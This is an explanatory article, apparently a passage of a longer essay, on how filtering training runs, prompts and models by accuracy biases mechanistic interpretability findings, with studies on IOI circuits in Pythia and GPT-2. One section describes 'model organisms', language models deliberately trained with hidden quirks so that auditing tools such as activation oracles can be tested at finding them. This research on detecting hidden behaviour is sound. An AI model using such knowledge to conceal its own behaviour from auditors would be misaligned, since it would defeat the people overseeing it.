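A model that fails IOI may still contain the information needed to solve it. *Detection Without Suppression* tracks 15 training runs from two model families and finds that accuracy drops below chance before it recovers. At one point in this dip, Pythia-160m was right only 41% of the time. It was favouring the wrong name, since a model that ignored the difference between the two names would score about 50%.

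The study used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a piece of information from a model's internal state. At the second mention of the repeated name, a probe identified the name as a repeat with 99% accuracy, even though the model's answers were mostly wrong. A probe on an untrained model already reached about 89%, so the 99% is less impressive than it looks. Still, the wrong answers can't be due to missing information about the repetition.

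To see how the model used this information, the study replaced the internal state at the second mention with one from a prompt in which the name was not a repeat. During the dip, the replacement raised the logit difference (the correct name's score minus the repeated name's score) by 0.94, so the information had been pushing the model towards the wrong name. After accuracy recovered, the same replacement lowered the difference by 4.13, so the information was now helping.

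A researcher who examined only checkpoints above 90% accuracy would see that detecting the repetition helps the model, and might assume it always had. The checkpoints in the dip show that detecting the repetition and using it correctly are separate steps. If another training run ended in this state, an accuracy filter would discard it along with runs that had learned nothing about the task, although the two fail for different reasons.

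### What recurs across training runs

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Sean Trott examined nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes without filtering them by accuracy. Trott looked for 1-back attention heads, which attend mainly to the previous token. A head's score is the average share of its attention that goes to the previous token, taken over every token after the first in a sentence. Trott calculated this score for every head at 16 checkpoints, using sentences from a collection of ten English stories.

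The timing was very similar across seeds. The highest score in each model began to rise sharply between about 500 and 2,000 training steps, or after roughly two billion tokens. The curves of two models of the same size but different seeds had an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for models of different sizes. In larger models, the score rose slightly earlier and peaked higher.

The position of these heads was less consistent across seeds. In Pythia-14m, for example, they tended to form in the third layer in some seeds and the fourth in others. A researcher who had studied one seed could therefore predict fairly well when such a head would appear in another, but not exactly where.

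Each curve shows the highest score among a model's heads, so the top-scoring head may change from one checkpoint to the next. Larger models have more heads and so more chances of a high score, which may partly explain their higher peaks. Trott did not test how the heads affect the models' predictions, so the study shows that an attention pattern recurs but not whether it serves the same function each time.

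He and colleagues did test function, in ten runs of Pythia-160m. As in their recurrent networks, they used a swap, this time exchanging the outputs of attention heads between IOI prompts with different correct answers. They counted a set of heads as sufficient if, after the swap, the model preferred the other prompt's answer on more than 90% of 1,000 pairs.

| Size of the smallest sufficient set | Training runs |
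|---|---|
| One head | 2 |
| Two heads | 4 |
| Three heads | 3 |
| Five heads (the smallest set found) | 1 |

All ten runs were between 91% and 99% accurate on IOI. The search covered every head and every pair of heads, so the sizes in the first three rows are exact. In the last run, it ruled out all single heads and pairs but may have missed a set of three or four heads.

An accuracy threshold of 90% would have kept all ten runs. A threshold of 97% would still have kept both a run that needed one head (99% accurate) and the run with the five-head set (97%). Some of the differences in set size could reflect small differences between heads, because a head that succeeds on 91% of pairs counts as sufficient and one that succeeds on 89% does not. But the best single head succeeded on 99.4% of pairs in one run and 23.6% in another, which is a large difference in how the answer is distributed across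 heads.

He and colleagues found more uniformity among five models with the GPT-2 small architecture that differed only in their seed. Each model needed two heads for IOI, and exactly one pair in each was sufficient. The original GPT-2 small needed three, but it was trained on different data, so the seed may not explain the difference. Someone who studied only these five models would have had little reason to expect the variation in Pythia.

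The size of the set also changed during training. Among 161 pairs of successive Pythia checkpoints whose accuracy differed by less than two percentage points, the size changed in 106 under at least one of three success thresholds. In one run, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 to the end of training. Over that period, the success rate of the best single head fell from a peak of 93% to 29%, and the smallest set found grew from one head to five. A researcher who analysed only one accurate checkpoint from this run might have reported a set of one head or a set of five.

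### Choosing prompts within one model

Researchers can also select prompts, for example by keeping only those that the model answers correctly. This selection changes which of a model's mechanisms they see, even though they study the same models.

Suppose a model receives 1,000 IOI prompts. On 600 of them it notices which name is repeated and gives the right answer every time. On the other 400 it falls back on naming the first person in the sentence, which is right half the time. The model then answers 800 prompts correctly:

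| Mechanism | All prompts | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices the repeated name | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| Names the first person | 400 | 200 | 200 |

If the researcher keeps only the correct answers, the share of prompts on which the model detects the repetition rises from 60% to 75%. The fallback also becomes harder to recognise, because the first person is the right answer on all 200 of its remaining prompts, and the 200 wrong answers that would have revealed it have been removed.

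Filtering prompts can also change the measured size of a circuit. Suppose a model is 91% accurate, and swapping two heads from one prompt into another transfers the model's answer on 97% of pairs. If model errors and transfer failures are independent, the swap produces the correct answer for the first prompt on about 89% of pairs, just below the 90% threshold for calling the heads sufficient. If the researcher first removes the prompts that the model gets wrong, the success rate rises to 97%, the two heads count as sufficient, and the researcher reports a smaller circuit for the same model.

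Keeping only the prompts a model answers correctly is reasonable for studying how it reaches its correct answers. This filter is less suitable for predicting what the model will do on a new prompt, since nobody knows in advance whether the model will answer it correctly. It also complicates comparisons between models. A model with 99% accuracy keeps nearly all its prompts, while one with 91% accuracy loses about a tenth of them, probably the harder ones.

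Selecting models restricts different conclusions than selecting prompts does. A researcher who studies every prompt but only models that solve IOI can describe those models' mistakes as well as their correct answers, but can't determine how often training produces a model that solves the task, or what internal features distinguish such models from those that fail. If the researcher filters both models and prompts, the conclusions cover only the correct answers of successful models.

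Searching for a circuit adds another selection step. Researchers try many sets of heads, keep the one with the best score, and may then report that same score. Part of the best score is often due to luck on the particular prompts. He et al. examined 855 claims that a circuit could be one head smaller, each of them false for every set their search had proposed. The search scores, based on 256 pairs of prompts, wrongly supported 151 of these claims (18%).

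New prompts reduce this error but do not remove it if the researcher again picks the best of several sets. When He and colleagues scored every proposed set on 100 sampled pairs, 12% of the false claims passed. With 2,000 pairs, 3.1% passed overall, but 15% passed among those that missed the threshold by two percentage points or less. They therefore developed a stopping rule that accounts for the number of sets tried, and it accepted about 0.1% of the false claims.

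### Models trained to show a hidden behaviour

Researchers who want to test an interpretability method need models whose hidden behaviour they already know. They often train a language model to show a chosen behaviour and call the result a model organism. A method passes the test if it finds the behaviour, but the value of the test depends on whether the trained behaviour is as hard to find as one that arises in ordinary training.

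Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, built 61 such models from two base models of about a billion parameters each, OLMo2-1B and gemma-3-1b-it. Each model had one of three harmless behaviours, or quirks. One group treated false facts about baking cakes as true, another favoured Italian food, and the third mentioned submarines whenever the conversation turned to the military.

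They used seven methods to train each quirk into a model. The first used example conversations, the second used documents that mentioned the quirk, and the third used pairs of answers from which the model learned to prefer the one with the quirk. The next three were the same methods with unrelated data mixed in. In the seventh, they changed some of the preference pairs in OLMo's original training data, so the model acquired the quirk during its normal training instead of afterwards. They also trained 96 student models on the answers of models that already had a quirk.

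One of the methods they tested was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal states. Its success in identifying the quirk varied greatly:

| Models tested | Average accuracy of the activation oracle |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Models with the quirk in their normal preference training | 10.8% |
| Students of models trained on conversations | 28.9% |
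| Students of models trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of models trained on preference pairs | 5.6% |

The oracle would look far more effective on a benchmark built only from directly trained models than on one built from students of models trained on preference pairs. No training method consistently produced the models that were easiest to interpret, and the order changed with the quirk, the base model and the interpretability method. Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably make the quirk harder to find. Across eight comparisons with OLMo models, it clearly lowered the oracle's accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

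Changing the order of the training data had little effect in the models with false facts about cakes. But those quirks were generally hard to detect, and low scores have less room to vary. Training on the three orderings also started from the same pretrained model, whereas the Pythia runs differed from the beginning of pretraining.

Szablewski and colleagues screened their models by quirk expression rate, the share of relevant prompts on which a model shows the quirk. Rather than just setting a minimum, they adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training data so that models with the same quirk had similar rates. On separate test prompts, the directly trained models' rates were within six percentage points of the rate for the model with the quirk in its normal training, except for a few in the cake group that were slightly below that range.

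Matching quirk strength allows a fairer comparison than setting a minimum would. With a minimum of 50%, one model might show its quirk 55% of the time and another 95%, and a detection method might find the second quirk more easily just because it is stronger. Matching largely rules out this explanation for differences between training methods. But because the models were tuned to match, they do not show how strong a quirk each training method would produce with typical settings.

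Szablewski and colleagues also excluded some models from the main results. They dropped the OLMo models trained on documents about submarines because an investigator could too easily guess the quirk from ordinary output, without examining the models' internals. They also dropped the gemma counterparts of these models, the students of both, and one student that wrote incoherent text. The remaining models are a good sample for testing whether access to a model's internals helps when its output reveals little about its quirk. They are less suitable for estimating how often an auditor who could also read the output would discover a quirk.

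It is still unclear how much a minimum expression rate would inflate the success of interpretability methods. Quirks expressed at higher rates seemed easier to find, but they also differed in subject matter. To separate the effects of rate and subject matter, Szablewski and colleagues suggest training models with the same quirk at several rates.

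## Ways to report and analyse the discarded networks

Szablewski and colleagues say which models they left out of their main results and why. Reporting this takes almost no effort and helps readers judge what they can conclude from the remaining models. Finding out what happened inside the discarded networks takes more work. The options range from repeating an analysis at a lower accuracy threshold to following every network through training.

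### Counting the runs

A paper that filters networks by accuracy should report the number trained, the number dropped and the number trained as replacements. Replacements can hide failures completely. If half of all runs fail and a researcher trains networks until five succeed, that takes ten runs on average, but the paper may mention only five seeds.

There seems to be no survey of how often interpretability papers report these numbers. The closest study is *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026), which examined the model cards of 300 fine-tuned language models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Model cards are documents that describe a model's training and performance. No card gave the share of training runs that fail, and only three gave results from more than one run. In two cases the developers disclosed that the released model was the best of three seeds, but they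 reported only that run.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) audits how ten interpretability papers tested the assumptions behind their causal claims. Three had a partial sensitivity analysis, and none had a test that could have shown an assumption to be false. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so these counts are not estimates for the whole field. They also did not record discarded runs.

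Even a complete count is weak evidence about the failure rate if there are few runs, as with the five seeds in the counting study. Choi and colleagues calculate that 59 runs without a failure are needed to show, with 90% confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 3.8%. Failures can also be frequent when the average score is good. In one of their set-ups, 12 of the 59 runs scored below the threshold of 0.70, although the mean score was 0.884.

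Choi and colleagues also recommend fixing the threshold and the number of runs before training starts. In the earlier example of 100 runs, a researcher who looks at the mechanisms first can raise or lower mechanism A's share by choosing the strict or the looser threshold. But a threshold chosen in advance may split a cluster of nearly identical scores, in which case the researcher can report results for both the original threshold and a better one.

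The failure rate can itself be a finding. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained nine copies of a 12-layer language model that differed only in seed, and five converged. Oskin averaged the results over those five and reported the other four as failures, without trying to repair them. When Oskin inserted a fixed rotation into the network, all nine seeds converged. With nine runs in each group, a difference this large would occur about 8% of the time if the rotation had no effect, so the improvement is suggestive but not certain.

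In another of Oskin's experiments, the failures were the main result. Oskin added a penalty to the loss to push the model's internal activity into a particular geometry, and six of eight runs collapsed. The easiest way to satisfy the penalty was to use fewer dimensions, which left the model unable to perform its task. If Oskin had reported only the two runs that didn't collapse, the penalty might have looked harmless.

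Oskin also checked that each run's internal activity still used enough dimensions, because a collapsed model can have a normal-looking loss. This check partly filters runs by their internal structure, so readers need to know about it as well as the perplexity requirement.

### Repeating the analysis at other thresholds

Counting the failures does not correct a mechanism's share, but a researcher can see how much the share depends on the filter by lowering the threshold in steps and plotting the share at each one. This requires analysing the networks that each step adds. In the 100-run example, moving from the strict threshold to the looser one adds 23 networks, of which 3 use mechanism A and 20 use mechanism B. The plot would show A's share falling because B is common just below the strict threshold.

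A threshold sweep varies only which trained networks are kept for analysis. The logic-gate experiment with different loss cutoffs tested something else, because it changed when training stopped.

If the share hardly moves, the result is more credible, but networks below the lowest threshold could still differ. A benchmark from another field has the same limitation. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) compares methods for predicting the time until an event such as death. Some of its 1,470 experiments crashed or ran out of time or memory, and the failures were concentrated in particular combinations of method and dataset. The researchers checked whether these uneven gaps distorted the comparison by repeating the analysis using only datasets on which every method had finished, but both versions exclude the failed runs.

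Lower thresholds also make the labels less reliable. Ordinary mistakes reduce IIA, so a network that uses mechanism A badly may look as if it uses neither mechanism. Mislabelling could therefore cause part of a change in the plot. A researcher can make this visible by plotting the number of networks without a clear label at each threshold. Choosing the thresholds in advance also helps, since a long sweep gives the researcher many chances to pick a favourable one.

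### Bounding a mechanism's share

A researcher who cannot analyse the discarded networks at all can still work out the most and the least they could change the result. The lowest possible share of A assumes that no discarded network uses it, and the highest assumes that they all do. With K equal to 1 for a network that passes the filter and 0 for one that does not, the bounds are

$$P(K=1)\,P(A\mid K=1)\;\le\;P(A)\;\le\;P(K=1)\,P(A\mid K=1)+P(K=0)$$

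| Filter | Mechanism A | Mechanism B | Unknown | A's share of networks that pass | A's possible share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 54 | 12 | 34 | 82% | 54% to 88% |
| Looser | 57 | 32 | 11 | 64% | 57% to 68% |
| None | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 60% |

The width of the range equals the share of runs discarded. Under the strict filter, the researcher can conclude that most networks use mechanism A, but not that B is rare, since B's share could be from 12% to 46%. If some failed networks use a third mechanism or none, the range for A still holds.

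The same calculation works for Oskin's models. In all five converged models, the output of attention was roughly at right angles to the directions from which the model reads its answer. If it is unknown whether the four failed runs share this property, the share of all nine runs that have it is between 56% and 100%.

These bounds cover only the runs the researcher trained. To estimate what the same training method would produce in future runs, the researcher must also allow for chance differences between samples. A conclusion about successful networks alone doesn't need the bounds.

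Analysing a random sample of the discarded networks can narrow a wide range considerably. Suppose the researcher picks 10 of the 34 networks that failed the strict filter and finds that two use mechanism A and eight use mechanism B. The best estimate is then that about 7 of the 34 use A, for an overall share of about 61%. The exact 95% confidence interval is 56% to 71%, compared with the original range of 54% to 88%. The sample has to be random because the failed networks that are easiest to interpret may not be typical. Any sampled network that the researcher can't classify widens the range again.

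### Scoring an explanation on the network's mistakes

To classify failed networks, a researcher needs a test in which not every mistake counts as evidence against an explanation. One way is to leave the mistakes out. Geiger and colleagues (2021) took only the examples that the network labelled correctly, and searched them for the largest set on which a candidate algorithm matched the network perfectly. This avoids the problem but discards the answers that could show why the network fails.

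A better option for failed networks is to compare the explanation with what the network does. Researchers who look for circuits often do this already. For example, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) uses circuit error, which compares a circuit with the full network, not with the correct answers. If the network answers "Paul" where the correct answer is "Maria", a circuit that also answers "Paul" counts as a match.

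For a candidate algorithm, this means writing a version that makes mistakes, such as the counter that can't go above 16. The researcher should report agreement on correct and incorrect answers separately. Suppose a network gets 80 of 100 questions right, and two explanations each agree with it 80 times:

| | Agreement on the 80 correct answers | Agreement on the 20 wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
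| First explanation | 78 | 2 | 80% |
| Second explanation | 68 | 12 | 80% |

The first explanation describes how the network succeeds but gives almost no information about its failures. The second predicts twelve of the mistakes, more than half. If each question has many possible answers, that is strong evidence that the second explanation has identified a cause of the errors. If each question has only two, random guessing would predict about ten of the mistakes, so twelve is unremarkable.

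A risk of this approach is that a researcher can keep adding exceptions until the algorithm reproduces every known mistake, and the result may be little more than a list of the network's answers. Researchers should therefore test the algorithm on inputs they did not use when writing it.

### Combining several algorithms

A network may also fail to match a candidate because it uses different procedures for different inputs. In the GPT-2 model that Pîslar and colleagues trained to add three numbers, every candidate with a real intermediate step was only partly accurate in the middle layers, so they developed a method that assigns different inputs to different candidates.

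First, they test each candidate by swapping internal states between every pair of inputs, in both directions. The addition task has 1,000 inputs, because each of the three numbers runs from 1 to 10. A pair scores 1 if both swaps give the result the candidate predicts, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does.

Next, they set a minimum IIA, such as 95%. For each candidate, they rank the inputs by how well their swaps worked and add them to a group one at a time, as long as the group's average stays at or above the minimum. They assign the largest group of inputs to its candidate, then repeat the process with the rest. They assign any inputs left over to the trivial algorithm, which adds all three numbers at once.

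The strength of the combined explanation is defined as the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial algorithm. A researcher can then choose between a strong explanation that is sometimes wrong and a weaker one that is almost always right.

Pîslar and colleagues also trained GPT-2 small to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". A network could work out the part in brackets and then apply the outer "not", or it could first rewrite the expression as "X or not Y". With a minimum IIA of 100%, individual candidates explained at most half of the 64 possible inputs, while one combination explained 75% and another 88%. With a minimum of 80%, every candidate explained all the inputs, so combining them made no difference. In the addition task, combinations also helped mainly when the minimum was between 90% and 100%.

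Both of these networks solved their tasks perfectly, so it is still unknown how well the method works on networks that failed. The trivial algorithm always gives the right answer, so it fits a perfect network but doesn't fit an inaccurate one on the inputs that the network gets wrong. The researcher would at least have to add candidate algorithms that make mistakes. The inputs in a group may also have nothing in common, in which case the explanation is a list of cases and can't predict which procedure the network will use on a new input.

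*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) applied the idea to larger language models that do make mistakes. The model reads a list of statements such as "Ann loves pie" and is then asked who loves pie. Earlier studies of short lists had concluded that models find the answer by its position in the list. With lists of 20 statements, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that position worked well at the beginning and end but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. The model also looked up the name paired with the word in the question and used a direct pointer to the answer.

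They separated these three mechanisms using swaps in which each mechanism would produce a different answer. They then built a combined model that adds the three contributions and spreads the contribution of position over neighbouring statements. This combined model reproduces a common error, in which the language model picks an answer from a statement close to the right one.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues measured how closely each explanation matched the probabilities that the language model gave to the possible answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The combined model scored 0.95 on average. Position alone scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 for giving every answer the same probability. They averaged the probabilities over 150 swaps for each combination of positions before comparing them, so the high score shows that the combined model predicts typical behaviour, but not necessarily each individual answer.

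### Checking for a mechanism where there may be none

These methods assume that a failed network has a mechanism compact enough to describe. It may instead have memorised some of the training examples, or training may have stalled before any general procedure formed. A flexible enough search will often find an explanation even when no such mechanism exists.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity related to the photographs, because it did not correct for the large number of comparisons. The paper gives a similar example from AI, in which a simple classifier used the internal states of a BERT model with random parameters to predict, with some success, whether film reviews were positive.

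It proposes running the same analysis on networks that cannot contain the mechanism, such as copies with random parameters, to see whether the real network does better. Partly trained versions could also serve as a comparison. If a failed network scores higher than all of 20 randomised copies, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. Some of these controls take very little compute, but for Distributed Alignment Search the researcher has to repeat the search on every copy, so 20 copies of each of 34 failed networks would require 680 additional searches.

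If a failed network does no better than the copies, the researcher should count its mechanism as unknown rather than absent, because the list of candidates may not include the right one.

An explanation may also depend on which prompts the researcher used. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard tested this by resampling the prompts for three standard language tasks 100 times and searching for a circuit each time. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections found in both divided by the number found in either. The average overlap was 0.561, which means that two circuits with 100 connections each would share about 72. Changing the search settings sometimes reduced the overlap to below 0.1.

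All these differences came from analysing the same trained models. A researcher who finds different circuits in a successful and a failed network therefore can't attribute the difference to the failure without checking how much the results vary within each network. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting this variation, and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8. If a failed network's circuit doesn't meet that threshold, its exact connections are weak evidence, although broader features such as its size may still be consistent.

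Since these checks multiply the work, it would help to sort networks into groups first and analyse only a few from each. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to test whether two networks use the same algorithm without knowing what the algorithm is. The researcher makes variants of each network by altering parts that do not affect how it does the task, then compares the variants' internal states. The networks probably use different algorithms if one network's variants resemble each other more than they resemble the other's, and probably use the same algorithm if the researcher can't tell the two sets of variants apart.

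Sun and Toneva tried this on 600 transformers, each of which used one of six known algorithms to check whether a list contained each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted duplicates. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the sorting and counting ones. But all of these networks were at least 96% accurate. To make the variants, a researcher also has to know which parts of a network are irrelevant to the task, which is harder to establish when the network does the task badly.

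### Following networks through training

The most resource-intensive option is to save each network at many points in training and study how it changes. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, by Biderman, Khan and colleagues, argues that AI research should treat models as snapshots of a changing process. Most circuit studies examine a single model, often at a single checkpoint, and can at best explain how that model produces an answer. Biderman and colleagues want researchers to explain why training led to the mechanism behind the answer, so that they can predict it in other models and eventually control it.

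One of their examples is neurons in image classifiers that respond to only one class of image. Studying these neurons once seemed a promising way to understand how the networks work, but later research found that the neurons harmed performance and were left over from early training. In another case, researchers changed when language models developed an internal representation of syntax, and confirmed that developing it led to a later jump in grammatical ability. They could not have shown this by analysing only the finished models.

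Saved checkpoints would make discarded runs much easier to interpret, although Biderman and colleagues do not discuss accuracy filters. A failed run may be going through the same stages as the successful ones, only more slowly. Researchers could test this by training it for longer, and if it then succeeds, it does not represent a separate mechanism. Another run may have solved the task and then lost the ability, as some of the memory networks did. Researchers can analyse that network at its most accurate checkpoint, where its mistakes interfere least with the tests. A run that takes a different path from the beginning is better evidence that training can lead to a different mechanism.

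Saving 20 checkpoints from each of 100 runs gives a researcher 2,000 networks to analyse. They can reduce this work by measuring something simple at every checkpoint and doing the full analysis only around sudden changes. The overall loss is a poor guide to when these changes happen because, as Biderman and colleagues note, particular skills can improve abruptly while the loss curve stays smooth.

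Existing collections of trained networks reduce the expense. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) uses a public set of 1,000 copies of a small image classifier, each trained from a different seed and saved after every epoch. Researchers could apply several accuracy thresholds to these networks and examine which ones each threshold removes, without training new ones. For language models, *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* points to the Pythia and OLMo 2 families, but says that filling the remaining gap will probably require coordination between institutions.

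Some researchers doubt that this effort is worthwhile. Biderman and colleagues consider the objections that engineering has succeeded without a theory of training, that neural networks are too complex for such a theory, and that safety problems need fixes now. They agree that quick fixes are often necessary, but argue that relying on them is why failures such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) keep recurring.

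*Toward a Theory of Generalizability* argues that not every study needs checkpoints. Researchers can locate a mechanism in finished models without them, but they need checkpoints to explain how the mechanism developed or why some runs never acquired it.
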